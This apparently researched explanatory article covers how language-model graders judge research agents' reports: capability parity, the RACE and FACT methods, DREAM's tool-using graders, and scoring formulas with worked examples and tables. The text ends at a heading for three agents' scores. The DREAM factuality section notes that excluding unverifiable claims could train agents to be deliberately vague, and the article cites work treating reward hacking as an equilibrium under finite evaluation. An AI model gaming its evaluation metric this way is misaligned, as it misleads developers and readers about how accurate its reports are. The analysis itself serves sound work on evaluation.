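# Capability parity: should the grader of a research agent have the tools the agent uses?

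## What a grader of research agents has to judge, and what it is usually given

A research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads sources over many steps and writes a long report with citations. Developers compare these agents by grading their reports. An expert may need up to an hour to review one report properly, so the grader is usually a second language model. This grader often gets only the text of the report and cannot look anything up. Capability parity is the principle that a grader should have abilities similar to those of the system it grades, including the ability to search and to check. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) named this principle.

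One question in their experiments asks for a compliance update on the legal status of TikTok in the United States, and in particular how close the deadline is for ByteDance, its Chinese parent company, to give up the US business. An agent that answered in late December 2025 but had read nothing newer than 1 January of that year would write a report that was a year out of date. The report could still be well written, name the right law, set out the conditions for an extension, describe the lawsuits against the law and cite a genuine news article for every sentence. But it would give the deadline as 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law that month, in a decision reproduced in Justia's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), and President Trump then extended the deadline several times. In December TikTok signed a deal for a US joint venture, which NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal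 To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025) reported on the 19th, and by then the deadline was 23 January 2026. A compliance officer who relied on the report would have the wrong deadline, which the question specifically asked about.

### Research agents and their reports

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "deep research" for problems that take several rounds of web search, some analysis and a finished report. The benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method) has 100 such tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. People with doctorates or long professional experience proposed all the tasks.

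The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes the steps Meituan's agent takes to produce one report. Several copies of the model first search on their own, and each proposes a plan. Another copy merges the plans, a critic looks for missing questions, and a reviser fills the gaps. Separate researchers then take one section each, search further and write it up with citations. An editor reads the assembled draft, finds repetitions and conflicts, and sends instructions to local editors, who rewrite single sections. The reader gets only the finished report, and the company that runs the agent usually keeps the trace, which is the record of searches, pages read and reasoning.

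There is no answer key for such a report. Two experts answering the TikTok question would pick different sources and give different weight to the court case and the sale, and both could do it well. Du and colleagues call a standard answer to a complex research question almost impossible to establish. But most of the particular claims in a report are simply right or wrong. The divestiture deadline, for example, is a single date on any given day. So a grader has to judge a piece of writing that could have taken many good forms and also check a large number of particular claims.

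### RACE: scoring the report as a piece of writing

*DeepResearch Bench* has two grading methods that together cover the usual designs. One of them, RACE, grades the quality of the report in four steps.

1. The grading model reads the task and decides how much each of four dimensions should count: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. It does this several times, and the method takes the average.
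2. For each dimension the model writes a list of criteria, the items to check the report for, each with its own weight. Such a list is a rubric.
3. A cleaning step removes all citations and the list of references from the report, since Du and colleagues found that long or complicated citation formats can upset the scoring.
4. The model reads the cleaned report next to a reference answer, a report on the same task that the benchmark's makers hold to be good, and gives both a mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion.

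The weighted marks add up to one number for the report under test, S(target), and one for the reference, S(reference). The final score is

100 × S(target) / (S(target) + S(reference)).

If the model weights a task's criteria at 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.35 for insight, 0.20 for instruction following and 0.15 for readability, a report with marks of 8, 7, 8 and 9 gets 7.80. A reference report with marks of 7, 7, 8 and 8 gets 7.35. The score is the report's percentage of the combined total, 7.80 / 15.15, or 51.5, where 50 means level with the reference. Du and colleagues added the reference because models that mark a report without one tend to give high marks to everything.

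The April 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent wrote the reference answers. They were still in use in September 2026, when the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* gave scores of 54.95 for ChatGPT's research agent, 53.43 for Claude's and 50.21 for Gemini's. A score of 54.95 means that ChatGPT's agent earned roughly a fifth more marks than the reference answers, which were by then seventeen months old.

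Not all benchmarks use model-written criteria. *DRBench Pro* (2026) lists expert reports, Wikipedia and graphs of linked facts as other sources of expected content, and most of the benchmarks compared in *DRACO* (2026) have rubrics designed by experts. In most of these, too, a language model applies the criteria to the text.

### FACT: checking the citations

FACT checks a report's citations, not the quality of its writing. A model extracts every statement that has a source, pairs each claim with its web address, and merges pairs that repeat the same fact from the same address. A program then downloads the text of each cited page, and the model decides whether that text supports the claim. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that are supported, calculated for each task and averaged over all tasks. A report with no citations scores zero. FACT also counts the supported pairs per report.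 In the original results, Gemini's agent had more supported citations per report than Perplexity's (111 compared with 31) but lower accuracy (81% compared with 90%).

FACT measures citation faithfulness, which is whether the cited source contains what the report attributes to it. This differs from factual correctness, which is whether the claim is true, whatever the source says. Ben Avraham and colleagues collected claims that are faithful to their sources but false. Suppose a report advises drivers to change their engine oil every 3,000 miles and links to a page that gives the same advice. FACT downloads the page, the model finds the figure, and the verdict is "support", even though modern cars on synthetic oil can go 7,500 to 10,000 miles between changes.

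Another of their examples is the claim that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity, which links to a 2019 study that did estimate this. They contrast it with a current figure of under 1%. This comparison is less clear-cut than the oil example, because the newer figure is a share of the volume of all cryptocurrencies, while the older one is a share of bitcoin transactions. A careful grader would have to decide what the sentence means before calling it false. FACT doesn't address whether it is false, because it only checks the claim against the cited page.

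A claim can also be true even though its citation doesn't support it. For example, a report might correctly state that the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law but link to an article from 2024, before the ruling. FACT catches this error, which is useful because a reader who follows the link won't find support for the claim.

The people who build these benchmarks already know this. In *DeepResearch Bench II*, a follow-up by the same group, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) concede that checking citations does not confirm the information, because the source may be unreliable. The LongCat team make the same point about FACT in their report.

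### What each method can detect

RACE can detect a missing topic, a muddled structure, an ignored instruction or a shallow argument. It cannot detect that a claim has no source, because the citations have been removed. Whether it detects a false claim depends on what the grading model learned in training. A static grader is a language model that judges only from the text it is given and what it learned in training, while an agentic grader gathers evidence or runs checks before it gives a verdict. RACE uses a static grader both to write the criteria and to apply them.

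Under one of RACE's criteria for the TikTok question, a report should give the exact initial deadline and explain the conditions and length of any extension. The out-of-date report does so in full. When Ben Avraham and colleagues ran RACE on this question, a report confined to sources from before 2025 scored 51.67 for comprehensiveness, and a report with current information scored 48.61. This is a small difference on one question and could be noise, but nothing in the criterion would have favored the current report. Ben Avraham and colleagues' own criterion requires a report to give 23 January 2026 as the current deadline, so whoever writes the criterion has to look up the date.

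Li and colleagues address the same weakness through the rubric. A criterion such as "gave reasons for labor loss" only names a topic, so a grader that lacks the relevant knowledge will pass any confident paragraph on it. A criterion that spells out the reason lets a static grader compare the report with the content it should have. They wrote 9,430 such criteria from expert articles, with more than 400 hours of expert review. Besides taking this much work, such criteria can go out of date. By July 2026 TikTok had new owners, with ByteDance keeping 19.9%, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026). In August the government lifted its restrictions on the app on federal devices, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Trump lifts TikTok ban on federal devices after ownership transfer*. A correct report would now lose marks under a December 2025 rubric that requires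 a deadline in January 2026. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by stating in each time-sensitive task which period the report should cover.

FACT brings in text from outside the report, but its grading model has no tools. A fixed program fetches only the page the agent cited, and the model cannot search for a second or newer source. For the TikTok report, it would receive a 2024 article containing the date 19 January 2025 and return "support". Claims without a citation produce no pair, so they are not checked.

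A false claim can pass both RACE and FACT if it is fluent, on topic and faithful to its source. Both methods also start from the finished report. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) objects that this gives a poor picture of the searching and reasoning behind the report. Du and colleagues started from the report because commercial agents do not expose those steps.

### How researchers test a grader

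To test a grader, researchers need cases where they already know the right verdict, called a label. Some labels come from people who read the same material, and others come from planted errors, which researchers put into a report on purpose.

Suppose a report makes 100 claims, ten of them false, and a grader flags twelve claims, six of which are false. The grader's recall, the share of false claims it found, is 6 out of 10, or 0.60. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, is 6 out of 12, or 0.50. Some studies combine the two in their harmonic mean, F1, which here is 0.55. The grader also left 84 of the 90 true claims unflagged, a share of 0.93. Balanced accuracy is the mean of this share and recall, here 0.77.

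| Grader | Recall | Precision | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 12 claims, 6 of them false | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Flags nothing | 0.00 | undefined | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Flags everything | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Because most claims are sound, a working grader and one that never flags anything can have similar plain accuracy, which is the share of all verdicts that are right. Balanced accuracy distinguishes them, because a grader that never flags anything scores only 0.5, the same as a coin toss on average.

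Du and colleagues tested FACT's model on 100 pairs of claims and URLs. It agreed with people on 96% of the pairs they judged supported and 92% of those they judged unsupported, for a balanced accuracy of 0.94. That is a good result for citation faithfulness. The labels recorded whether the page supports the claim, so the test doesn't show whether the claim is true.

A whole report has no such label, so researchers fall back on preferences. *DeepResearch Bench* compared its grader, RACE, with three experts who scored four agents' reports on each of 50 Chinese tasks. Across the 300 pairs of reports, six per task, RACE preferred the same report as the experts 71.33% of the time, compared with 58.89% for a model that was just given the report and asked for a mark. The experts agreed with one another 68.44% of the time. In May 2026 the team moved RACE to a newer model, GPT-5.5, and the project's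 README now lists its agreement as 73.00%, with 68.78% among people.

Grading may not be a solved problem even when a grader matches experts better than they match each other. The experts spent about an hour and a half on the four reports for each task, or some 22 minutes per report, while Du and colleagues estimate that a thorough review takes 30 to 60 minutes. Few of the experts can have looked up many of the claims in that time. If they mostly judged the reports just by reading them, a grader that never checks a fact can agree with them almost as well as one that does.

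## The argument that a grader needs its subject's abilities

Ben Avraham and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed the principle of capability parity in a paper published in February 2026 and in the proceedings of a language-processing conference that July. They argue that a grader "should possess a similar set of capabilities as the researcher", meaning the research agent, including the ability to retrieve, verify and reason over information. A grader has a capability mismatch when it lacks an ability it needs to judge what it is meant to measure. For example, a model that cannot look anything up is mismatched for scoring factual correctness, though it may be fine for scoring how well the sentences read.

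### What five benchmarks measure

Ben Avraham and colleagues based the principle on a survey of five benchmarks for research agents: DeepResearchGym, DeepResearch Bench (which uses RACE and FACT), ResearchRubrics, DeepResearch Arena and LiveResearchBench. They sorted what these benchmarks measure into four areas of quality:

- Presentation quality covers clear sentences, sensible sections and useful headings, whether or not the content is right.
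- Task compliance covers explicit instructions, such as a requested format, and the topics that a complete answer should include.
- Analytical depth covers the reasoning, including causal explanations and the weighing of conflicting evidence.
- Source quality covers both citation faithfulness and factual correctness.

They also recorded who writes and who applies the criteria in each area. In the table below, a workflow is a fixed sequence of steps like FACT's.

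| Benchmark | Who writes the criteria for presentation, compliance and depth | Who applies them | What checks source quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearchGym | People and a model for compliance; fixed criteria for the rest | A model | A workflow |
| DeepResearch Bench | A model | A model | A workflow |
| ResearchRubrics | People | A model | A model, with criteria written by people |
| DeepResearch Arena | A model | A model | A workflow |
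| LiveResearchBench | People and a model; fixed criteria for depth | A model | A model and a workflow |

The five benchmarks and four areas give 20 combinations. A language model applies the criteria by itself in 16, and a workflow does some or all of the grading in the other four. None uses a grader that can search for its own evidence.

Ben Avraham and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks cover presentation and compliance thoroughly but mostly judge source quality only by checking citations. Few directly test whether claims are true, whether they are current, or whether outside evidence supports the reasoning. The researchers call the result the "mirage of synthesis", in which a report looks sound because it reads well and cites its sources faithfully, even though its facts or logic are wrong.

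The way the survey built its four areas limits what it can show. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, read the code and documentation of four of the benchmarks (all but DeepResearch Arena) and extracted 48 criteria. It then grouped them under a rule that every group had to draw on more than one benchmark. Grouping existing criteria cannot reveal a quality that no benchmark measures. The resulting description of source quality covers citations, source checks and credible evidence, while factual correctness regardless of citation appears only in the fuller definition in the body of the paper. So the gap the survey reports comes from comparing the benchmarks with its own standard for a good report. That standard is reasonable, but a survey of designs can't show how often the graders reach wrong verdicts.

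### Why the same text gets the same verdict

The case for parity doesn't depend on the survey, because it follows from what a static grader is. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, define such a grader as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the work under review, C is the context that comes with it (such as a rubric, a reference answer or part of a trace) and ŷ is the verdict. A function always gives the same output for the same input. A model that samples its words at random can give different verdicts on two runs, but the probability of each verdict stays the same. The sentence "ByteDance's current deadline is 19 January 2025" was true on 1 January 2025 and false that December. If neither the report nor the context changes in between, a static grader has to treat the sentence the same way on both dates, so it is wrong on one of them.

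Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, connect this to a general result in information theory, the data-processing inequality:

I(W; V) ≤ I(W; Z)

W is the state of the world, Z is everything the grader receives, and V is its verdict. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds when the world can affect the verdict only through Z. If Z is the same whether a claim is true or false, the right-hand side is zero, so the verdict carries no information about the truth. A larger model, longer reasoning or a vote among ten copies of the model won't help, because they only process Z further.

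Their example involves an assistant that answers questions from retrieved passages. A user asked what a second-story addition costs on average, and the assistant replied that its passages did not allow an answer. A grader that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. But one of the passages gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and the same grader flagged the error once it could read the passages.

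Kumar and colleagues turn this into a condition for an adequate grader. Two situations may look the same to the grader only if every possible answer deserves the same verdict in both. So a grader doesn't have to see everything, only enough to separate the cases that deserve different verdicts. They note that they did not estimate mutual information for any real grader. The inequality explains why a static grader can fail, but not how often one will.

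You and colleagues define an agentic grader by a loop:

1. From its current notes s, the grader chooses a check a, such as a search.
2. The check returns a result o.
3. The grader adds the result to its notes and chooses again.
4. When it stops, it derives the verdict ŷ from the notes.

The grader's notes start with the TikTok report. The grader then searches for the current deadline and finds a news page from December 2025. A different deadline would have changed the news page but not the report's text, so only a grader that searches can tell which deadline is current.

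Their definition also includes graders that use only the supplied text, such as a panel of models that criticize and revise one another's verdicts. Such a panel may reason better than one model, but its verdict is still a function of x and C, so the inequality limits it just as much. The argument for parity therefore supports giving graders outside evidence, which some agentic graders lack.

A static grader can also use what it learned in training, so it can reject "London is the capital of France" without looking anything up. But this knowledge is out of date for facts that changed after its training data ends. Putting today's date in the context would let the grader detect that a January 2025 deadline has passed, but wouldn't supply the new deadline.

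Newer training data may not fully solve this. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and then on the same sentences with a different answer. When asked directly, the models gave the new answer. But when asked whether the old answer was correct, they still tended to answer yes, as they did for the new one. The training sentences had never stated that the old answer was wrong, and news reports often don't either. A grader trained on reports of the December deal could therefore still approve the January 2025 deadline. The models were small (3 to 15 billion parameters), but Davidson and colleagues report similar patterns in much larger commercial models.

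### A hundred claims that read alike

Suppose a report makes 100 claims, 60 true and 40 false, and nothing in their wording or in the grader's training distinguishes the true ones from the false ones. A static grader does best by accepting them all, which gives 60 correct verdicts. Flagging some at random would lower the expected number.

Now give the grader a search tool. The table shows a search that works well and one that works badly.

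| Grader | False claims caught (of 40) | True claims kept (of 60) | Right verdicts (of 100) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, accepts everything | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Good search | 34 | 54 | 88 | 0.88 |
| Poor search | 20 | 36 | 56 | 0.55 |

Searching beats accepting everything only if the grader catches more false claims than it rejects true ones. With the good search, it catches 34 false claims and rejects 6 true ones. With the poor search, it catches 20 and rejects 24, so it does worse than accepting everything. Its verdicts still carry some information, because its balanced accuracy is slightly above chance. But 24 of the 44 claims it rejects are true, so a rejected claim is more likely to be true than false.

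The result also depends on how many claims are false. If 90 of the 100 were true, the good search would average 89.5 right verdicts at the same error rates, while accepting every claim would get 90 right. Accepting a false claim may do far more harm than an unnecessary second look, so accuracy is a poor way to choose a grader. The data-processing inequality limits only the grader without evidence, and a grader with a search tool can score above that limit but could also score below it.

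Tools should also matter less where the text already contains what the grader needs. A grader can often compare two worked solutions to a mathematics problem without outside evidence, but it needs such evidence to check a report on the current status of TikTok. You et al. compared agentic and non-agentic graders on three benchmarks of ready-made answer pairs and found no consistent advantage for either. On JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the best agentic grader scored 66.7% and the best non-agentic one 67.7%. The graders differed in their underlying models and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools.

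### Equal tools, information, skill and effort

"Similar capabilities" could mean that the grader has the same tools, information or skill as its subject, or that it can put in as much effort. A grader can match its subject in one of these and fall short in another.

Giving a grader the agent's tools does not guarantee that it has enough information to judge the agent's answer. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studies a research assistant for a historical archive at the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The archive has 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the assistant's search tool returned at most 20 of them, under the heading "Found 20 document(s)". An answer that the archive holds exactly 20 such documents would be false but would match the tool's output.

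Jeffries wrote 30 false answers that relied on misleading tool output of this kind and gave each to three grading models along with that output. The models accepted the answers in all 90 cases. When Jeffries changed only the wording of the output to state the missing limits, the models rejected the answers every time. The models read the output without running the tool, but a grader that ran the same search would have received the same misleading heading. Better wording helped much less with a fourth kind of error, in which answers confused two numbering systems. The three models judged ten of these false answers, and better wording reduced acceptances from 18 to 14 of 30 verdicts.

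The question put to the grader also mattered. In a separate test, Jeffries gave grading models 46 false answers that agents had written, along with the missing facts. When asked whether the answers were *supported*, the models still accepted them in 56 of 92 verdicts. When asked whether the answers were *correct*, they accepted none. A grader with the right information can therefore still fail if it is instructed to judge the wrong property, as FACT's grader is instructed to judge citation faithfulness rather than truth.

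Skill is harder to supply than a tool. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an analysis of research that people delegate to AI agents, argues that checking whether a statistical method suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the method. Suppose an agent analyzes repeated measurements of the same patients as if they came from different people. A grader could download the data, rerun the analysis and get the same result. The grader will find the mistake only if it knows that the method assumes independent observations.

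A grader may need less skill than its subject to check simple facts. In experiments with invented facts, Davidson and colleagues found that models learned to recognize a correct answer before they could produce it, and that recognition lasted longer when training moved on to other material. This suggests that a somewhat weaker model could check a stronger one's names and dates, though not its choice of statistical method.

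Equal effort may be the least adequate form of parity. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* points out that a human checker has to reconstruct the agent's reasoning before judging it, and that tired people with a deadline tend to skim. Software doesn't get tired, but its budget is limited. DREAM's factuality check, for example, covers only the 30 most important claims in a report. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) generalizes this by assuming that the share of an agent's work that a fixed evaluation covers never rises, and may fall, as the agent becomes more capable. It supports this assumption with the data-processing inequality, arguing that more capable agents produce longer and more complicated work. But the inequality doesn't limit how much a grader can take in, so the conclusion also depends on the grader's capacity staying the same while the work grows.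 That is plausible for a grader with a fixed number of searches, but less so for one whose budget grows with the report.

### Getting the evidence without the tools

The argument shows that a grader needs the missing evidence, but not that it needs its subject's tools to get it, because someone else can put the evidence into C. A grader with an answer key can mark a mathematics competition without being able to solve the problems, and one with a good set of unit tests, which run a program on inputs with known correct outputs, can check code without reading it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay on tasks that are easier to check than to do, describes both as front-loading, where somebody does the hard work once and every later check takes little effort.

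Some answers are easy to check even without a key, including those to the questions in BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark for web-browsing agents. Suppose a question asks for a novel from the 1950s whose author had worked as a lighthouse keeper and whose setting is a town that a reservoir later flooded. An agent might have to go through hundreds of pages to find it. Once the agent names a novel, a grader can check the date, the author and the town with three quick searches. The grader still uses a search tool, but it needs much less persistence and planning than the agent did. Without a key, though, the searches would show only that the novel fits the description, and another novel might fit too.

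For one of DREAM's own measures, an agent searches the web and writes yes/no questions about what a good report should contain, and a static model then applies them. DREAM's design rule is to give each measure the simplest grader that has the abilities the measure requires. This principle is weaker than general parity between grader and subject, and easier to defend. It also makes the diagnosis of the five benchmarks seem a little too broad, because a person who looks up the facts and writes them into a rubric has already given a static grader its evidence.

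These shortcuts are hard to apply to a research report. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, argues that BrowseComp's approach does not carry over to long reports with many claims. The essay on verification adds that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. A grader can check the TikTok deadline with one search, but to check that the report has left out no important development, it has to look for things the report never mentions, which is close to doing the research again.

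Answer keys can be incomplete. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a study of short-answer grading, models without a reference answer tend to accept wrong answers, while models that rely only on references reject correct answers that the references omit. Omissions are a bigger problem for reports, which can be good in many different ways. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that a reference helped graders on questions with a single right answer but not on news summaries.

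Developers who give their graders tools disagree about how much of the subject's work the grader should repeat. *DeepFact* (2026) comes close to full parity by adapting existing research agents to check claims. Its own checking agent reads the whole report for context, searches broadly, asks detailed questions about each document it finds, and continues until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget.

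*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report on a commercial research agent, argues against having a checker solve the whole problem again. If the checker is about as capable as the agent, its solution can contain as many errors, which leaves two unreliable answers and no good way to choose between them. Apodex's developers instead give the checker one claim with its evidence and have it look for counterexamples, consult a different type of source and check details such as dates and formulas. This task is smaller than the agent's, but the checker can still search and can be as large a model as the agent.

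*Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) offers some evidence for the narrower approach. Its checker splits the review of an agent's work into small questions aimed at likely weaknesses, then looks up the answers. On one agent's attempts at a set of web research questions, the full checker's F1 score was 12% to 48% higher than that of versions that lacked either the splitting step or the lookup step. The version without lookups was right every time it flagged an error, but it missed many errors. These results suggest that a smaller task makes tools more useful but does not replace them.

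### Whether equal abilities are enough

Suppose an agent gets 10 of 100 claims wrong, and its grader is also wrong about 10 of the 100. If the grader's mistakes fall at random, it will miss about one of the agent's ten errors, but if it makes the same mistakes as the agent, it will miss all ten. Both graders are as capable as the agent, but only the first is useful for finding the agent's errors.

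A grader may share its subject's mistakes, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that grading models mark wrong answers as right when they would have given the same wrong answer. Giving the grader the same search engine as its subject could add to the problem, because both may find the same outdated article at the top of the results. A grader that reads different sources may therefore be better at catching errors than one that matches its subject in every respect, even if it is a weaker researcher.

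## How a grader with its own tools works, step by step

Ben Avraham and colleagues built DREAM to put capability parity into practice. Before any report comes in, an agent researches the question and writes criteria for a good answer. Several graders then apply those criteria and some fixed ones to each report, producing six separate scores. Most of the published tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grading model.

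### Phase one: researching the question

The agent that writes the criteria works by writing and running short programs that can search the web, the preprint server arXiv and the code-sharing site GitHub. It first chooses the tools that suit the question, to avoid irrelevant results, and then researches the answer.

The grader uses this research to write a checklist of yes/no questions about key facts. The TikTok checklist has 14 items, including whether the report gives 23 January 2026 as the current deadline, whether it mentions the joint-venture deal of December 2025, and whether it mentions that TikTok has about 170 million US users.

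The agent also writes open questions about the report's reasoning, each with a validation plan that lists what to extract from the report, what to look up independently and how to compare the two. For the TikTok question, the grader might find the report's reasons for expecting the sale to close on time, look up whether Chinese regulators have approved it, and decide whether the conclusion still follows.

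The criteria are written before the reports, so every agent that answers a question is graded on the same ones. Human raters also preferred them to criteria written without search. They still go out of date. One TikTok item requires the report to say that about 31 days remain until the deadline, which was wrong by early January. Anyone who reuses such a question later has to run phase one again.

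### Phase two: matching graders to measures

DREAM assigns each measure to the simplest adequate grader, which may be a static model, a workflow or an agent that decides what to look up.

| Measure | Who writes the criteria | Who applies them | Outside evidence during grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | Fixed rubric | Model | None |
| Key-information coverage | Agent | Model | None |
| Reasoning quality | Agent | Agent | Whatever the agent looks up |
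| Factuality | Fixed procedure | Workflow | Web search results |
| Citation integrity | Fixed procedure | Workflow | The cited pages |
| Domain authoritativeness | Fixed rubric | Workflow | None beyond the names of the cited sites |

Only reasoning quality has a grader that acts freely. Coverage needs tools to write the items but not to mark them.

Like FACT, the factuality check follows a fixed program, but it searches the web instead of fetching only the cited page.

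### Scoring coverage and reasoning

Key-information coverage is the share of checklist items that the report satisfies:

coverage = items answered "yes" / all items

A report that satisfies seven of the 14 TikTok items scores 0.50. In one of DREAM's tests, the report limited to sources from before 2025 got that score.

All items count equally. Suppose a report gets everything right except the current deadline. It fails two items, the date and the number of days left, and scores 12/14, or 0.86. A report that gives the right deadline but leaves out the number of users and the value of the deal gets the same score, even though the question was about the deadline. Coverage also checks only the items on the list, so a false statement about anything else doesn't lower the coverage score.

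For reasoning quality, the agent carries out the validation plans and searches for evidence as it goes. It starts at 10 points and deducts some for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and counter-evidence that the report ignored. The final score is

reasoning quality = points left / 10.

If the grader takes off two points for an unsupported causal claim and one for ignoring a contrary source, the report gets 0.70. The rubric lists these kinds of fault but doesn't set a fixed deduction for each, so the grader could find the same faults in two runs and give different scores.

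### Checking the facts

The factuality check has four steps:

1. A model extracts the 30 factual claims that matter most to the question. It has the current date, so it can interpret phrases such as "current status".
2. For each claim, a model writes several neutrally worded search queries. For the claim that inflation dropped to 2%, it would search for "current inflation rate", because a search for "inflation dropped to 2%" would favor pages that agree. A program runs the queries and removes duplicate results.
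3. A model goes through the results twice, once for passages that support the claim and once for passages that contradict it.
4. A model reads the claim with both sets of passages and labels it supported, partly supported, contradicted or unverifiable. "Unverifiable" means that the evidence is missing, indirect or too weak.

For example, a claim might give ByteDance's current deadline as 19 January 2025. A search for "TikTok divestiture deadline" could return 2024 articles that give this date and December 2025 articles that give the later date. A grader that looked only for support could stop at a 2024 article. DREAM's opposing pass should also pick out the December 2025 articles, but the model in step 4 still has to recognize that they supersede the older ones.

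These steps run only once, so if the queries miss the right page, the workflow will probably label the claim unverifiable.

The grader in *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searches more sparingly. It requests an outside check only when a claim could affect its judgment. The check starts with the page the report cites and moves to a limited web search if needed. This approach could fail on the TikTok claim, because the cited 2024 article supports the old deadline and the grader might never run the search that would find the new one.

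DREAM turns its labels into a score as follows:

factuality = (supported + 0.5 × partly supported) / (supported + partly supported + contradicted)

Suppose that 18 of a report's 30 claims are supported, 6 partly supported, 3 contradicted and 3 unverifiable. The top of the fraction is 18 + 3 = 21, the bottom is 18 + 6 + 3 = 27, and the score is 0.78.

Because partly supported claims get half credit, very different reports can get the same score. A report with 20 partly supported claims scores 0.50, and so does one with 10 supported and 10 contradicted claims.

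### Claims that the grader cannot verify

The denominator excludes unverifiable claims. A report with 10 supported claims and 20 unverifiable ones therefore scores 10/10, or 1.0, although the grader confirmed only a third of the claims it checked.

This rewards an agent for making doubtful claims hard to check. If the three contradicted claims in the earlier example had been too vague to verify, the score would have risen from 21/27 (0.78) to 21/24 (0.88). Training an agent on this score could therefore teach it to be vague.

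There is a reasonable case for leaving these claims out, since a search can fail for reasons unrelated to the report's quality. The evidence may be behind a paywall, or the search engine may rank it too low. But other developers count them. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also searches for evidence on both cited and uncited claims, and labels each one right, wrong or unknown. It divides the number of right claims by the total number of claims, so the report with 20 unverifiable claims would score 0.33. *DailyReport* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio. *Nomad* (2026), which checks claims against their cited sources, gives a quarter of full credit when it cannot retrieve the cited content, which would give the report an average of 0.50.

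Wang and colleagues published the average number of right, wrong and unknown claims per report for nine commercial agents, so we can compare the two formulas on real reports. The last column leaves out the unknown claims, as DREAM would.

| Agent | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Right / all claims | Right / (right + wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 47.65 | 2.23 | 8.02 | 82.3% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.65 | 4.16 | 16.18 | 76.6% | 94.1% |
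| DeepSeek | 19.17 | 1.81 | 4.10 | 76.4% | 91.4% |
| OpenAI | 35.04 | 2.72 | 8.22 | 76.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3 | 27.11 | 3.36 | 6.34 | 72.4% | 89.0% |
| Doubao | 56.12 | 7.43 | 17.20 | 69.5% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4 | 29.15 | 5.44 | 12.57 | 61.8% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.79 | 6.16 | 16.35 | 60.7% | 85.0% |
| Perplexity | 36.16 | 9.08 | 16.10 | 58.9% | 79.9% |

Leaving out the unknown claims raises the scores by 13 to 24 points but hardly changes the ranking. OpenAI's agent moves ahead of DeepSeek's, and Claude's moves ahead of Grok's. The reports date from 2025, before either benchmark came out, so the developers could not have trained their agents to exploit the scores. If they did, leaving out the unknown claims might change the ranking more.

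### Checking the citations

Citation integrity combines citation faithfulness (CF) with claim attribution (CA), the share of a report's verifiable claims that have a citation. To measure faithfulness, a workflow retrieves each cited page, and a model labels the claim supported, partly supported, neutral, contradicted or unverifiable. "Neutral" claims count against the report, but unverifiable ones again drop out:

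CF = (supported + 0.5 × partly supported) / (supported + partly supported + neutral + contradicted)

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

citation integrity = 2 × CA × CF / (CA + CF)

Suppose a report makes 40 verifiable claims and cites a source for 30 of them, so CA is 0.75. Of those 30, 12 are supported, 6 partly supported, 6 neutral, 3 contradicted and 3 unverifiable. CF is then 15/27, or 0.56, and citation integrity is 0.64.

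The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. A report that cites sources for only 4 of its 40 claims, but does so faithfully each time, has a CA of 0.10 and a CF of 1.0. Its citation integrity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55. FACT, which ignores uncited claims, would give this report a citation accuracy of 100%.

A separate measure, domain authoritativeness, scores the reputation of the cited sites. A model rates each site from 1 to 10, with government agencies and leading universities at the top and social media near the bottom. The score is the average rating divided by 10.

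### Grading the writing without tools

To grade writing quality, a model scores the report's ideas and content, organization, and sentence fluency, with equal weight on each. Unlike RACE, this method uses no reference answer. Its rubric suits some formats better than others, since 40% of the organization score depends on how logically the report groups its bullet points.

Ben Avraham and colleagues compared this measure with RACE on 300 reports, written by six agents in answer to 50 questions. For each question, they ranked the agents by both methods and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's τ. This is the number of pairs of agents that both methods put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The average τ across questions was 0.6, which for the 15 pairs that six agents make corresponds to 12 pairs in the same order and 3 in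 opposite orders.

The researchers report that people judging readability usually reach agreement of 0.5 to 0.7 with one another. The result here, however, measures agreement with RACE, another static grader. It shows that a static grader without a reference answer can still mostly agree with one that has it. The result is linked to human judgment indirectly, through RACE's own agreement with experts.

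### Scores for three research agents

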